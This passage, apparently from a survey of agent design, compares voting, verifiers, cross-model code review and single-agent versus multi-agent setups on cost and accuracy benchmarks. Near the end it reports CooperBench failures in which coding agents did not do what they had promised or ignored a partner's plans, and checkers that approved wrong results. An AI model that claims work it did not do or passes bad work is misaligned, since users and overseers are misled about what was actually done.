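Mathematics problems have no such tests, but the explorer can answer many times and take the most common answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares this majority vote with a verifier that writes out 32 checks of every solution. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH benchmark, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best score by 3.8%.

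The DREAM experiments give a more favourable result for a different kind of checker. A trained model read each partial solution and returned only a plus or a minus, and the search continued from the partial solutions the checker rated highest. Using the same Llama model, this search solved 61.0% of MATH problems with about 2,000 tokens per problem, while a majority vote solved 51.4% with about 13,000. However, the checker was four times the size of the explorer, and the token counts appear to exclude the text it read. Even so, a short verdict from a trained checker may be a better use of tokens than a long written check.

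Voting is also of little use to most coding agents, because two attempts rarely produce identical code. These agents need tests or a judge to choose between attempts, and the second attempt is wasted if the judge chooses badly.

### A stronger explorer instead of a critic

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 recent competition problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the draft or a corrected version.

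| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |

A review by Opus added 18 points to GPT-5.5's score. But Opus alone solved two more problems than the pair for about half the money. Since the reviewer could rewrite everything, Opus apparently gained nothing from starting with GPT-5.5's draft. GPT-5.5 reviewing itself also cost more than Opus alone and solved fewer problems, though it was faster.

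The order of the models matters because the second model can break working programs as well as fix failing ones. Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures and broke 5 of its 83 successes. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Opus's 10 failures and broke 13 of its 106 successes. Some of the fixes may not have needed a model. In one, Opus only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program, which a harness could do automatically.

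Xiang and colleagues did not test two independent attempts by GPT-5.5, which would have cost $0.38, less than a draft and a review by Opus. Their result may also not apply to long runs, because their reviewer did about as much work as the writer, whereas a critic on a long run can read far less than the explorer. In the 100-step example, a model that costs five times as much per token would cost 25.25 as the explorer, but the pair with that model as critic would cost 10.30. The stronger explorer would have to finish in far fewer steps, or succeed much more often, to justify its higher cost.

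### One agent or several with the same amount of thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required combining several facts, and the agents had no tools. None of the teams was an explorer and critic pair. The closest was debate, in which two models answer separately and criticise each other before another model call decides the final answer. Another kind of team was the ensemble, in which several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four models and two sets of questions.

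| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A single agent did slightly better than either team at budgets of 500 tokens or more, though its lead almost disappeared at the largest budgets. The result at 100 tokens means little because that is too few for useful reasoning. Debate beat the ensemble at every budget below 10,000 tokens, so mutual criticism can be a better use of a small budget than extra attempts.

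One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue with a 5,000-token budget, where debate scored 47.0% and a single agent scored 41.9%. Telling the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which suggests that it had not been using its full budget.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well. Let *C* be everything the lone agent can read, *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*, and *Y* the right answer. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

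*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, a summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises.

This argument is weaker against an explorer and critic pair. The explorer usually keeps its own context and adds the critic's comment to it, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary. The comment can also be a source of new evidence if the critic runs a test or has information the explorer lacks.

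The argument also assumes that a model makes full use of what it reads. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team of agents working in sequence beat a single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. A long trajectory is more like the second case, because most of its text is intact but no longer relevant, so the experiment only weakly supports adding a second agent on long runs.

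Equal thinking is also not equal cost. The limit excludes the tokens a model reads, which were the entire cost in the 100-step example.

### Teams that use tools

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared tool-using agents working alone and in four kinds of team, with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The team closest to an explorer and critic pair has a lead agent that divides the task among several workers, checks their results and combines them. The table shows average success rates in percent.

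| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 |

The large gain in finance probably comes from dividing the work, which a critic does not do. One worker can read the news while another reads company filings. PlanCraft tasks often take only a few steps that must happen in order, and the teams wasted effort looking up recipes and inventories that any agent could see. The SWE-bench result is close to a tie, because the gap is two or three runs out of 160 and each model attempted only 20 issues.

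The budgets were probably not equal. According to the paper, all systems used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the team with a lead agent, at nearly the same success rate. This difference is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens overall, so the comparison probably favours the team.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it resembles the prediction from human pairs that strong explorers have less to gain. But the statistical effect behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks, which was six. Being below the threshold did not guarantee a gain either, as the Terminal-Bench result shows.

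The lead agent did catch some errors. Failures to use facts established earlier fell from 16–25% with one agent to 8% with a lead agent. The paper also reports that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams without checking and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Overall, the team with a lead agent failed 53.7% of its tasks, and the single agent failed 53.4%.

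In a further experiment on the web research tasks, teams with strong workers and a weaker lead agent did better than teams with a strong lead and weaker workers. This held in all three model families. If it also applies to pairs, a designer whose budget allows only one strong model should make it the explorer.

### When agents coordinate or check badly

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement less like an explorer and critic pair, in which two coding agents each add a separate feature to the same codebase and neither is responsible for checking the other. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The pairs failed more often even though they had a larger total budget, since each agent could take up to 100 actions.

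Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why. In 42% of them, one agent had announced its plans and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. These agents worked in separate copies of the code, so they could not check each other's promises. A critic that reads the explorer's commands and results can check them, but the explorer can still ignore a clear message.

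Checking can fail too. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts, and sorted the failures into types. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks failures down by these types. It presents the figures as its own, but they match those of Cemri and colleagues where the two sets overlap and probably come from the same runs.

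| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between agents | 32.3% |
| of which: ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Poor checking or stopping | 23.5% |
| of which: stopping too early | 6.2% |
| of which: missing or incomplete check | 8.2% |
| of which: wrong check | 9.1% |

The systems were mostly larger teams, so the share of each failure type could be quite different for a pair. For instance, ignored advice was rare in these systems but common among the Cadence failures.

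*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also reports that checking failures strongly predict whether a task fails. That is partly true by definition, since a wrong check means approving a wrong result. Among these failures, wrong checks were slightly more common than missing ones, so a designer who adds a critic to supply a missing check also needs to find out how often it approves bad work.
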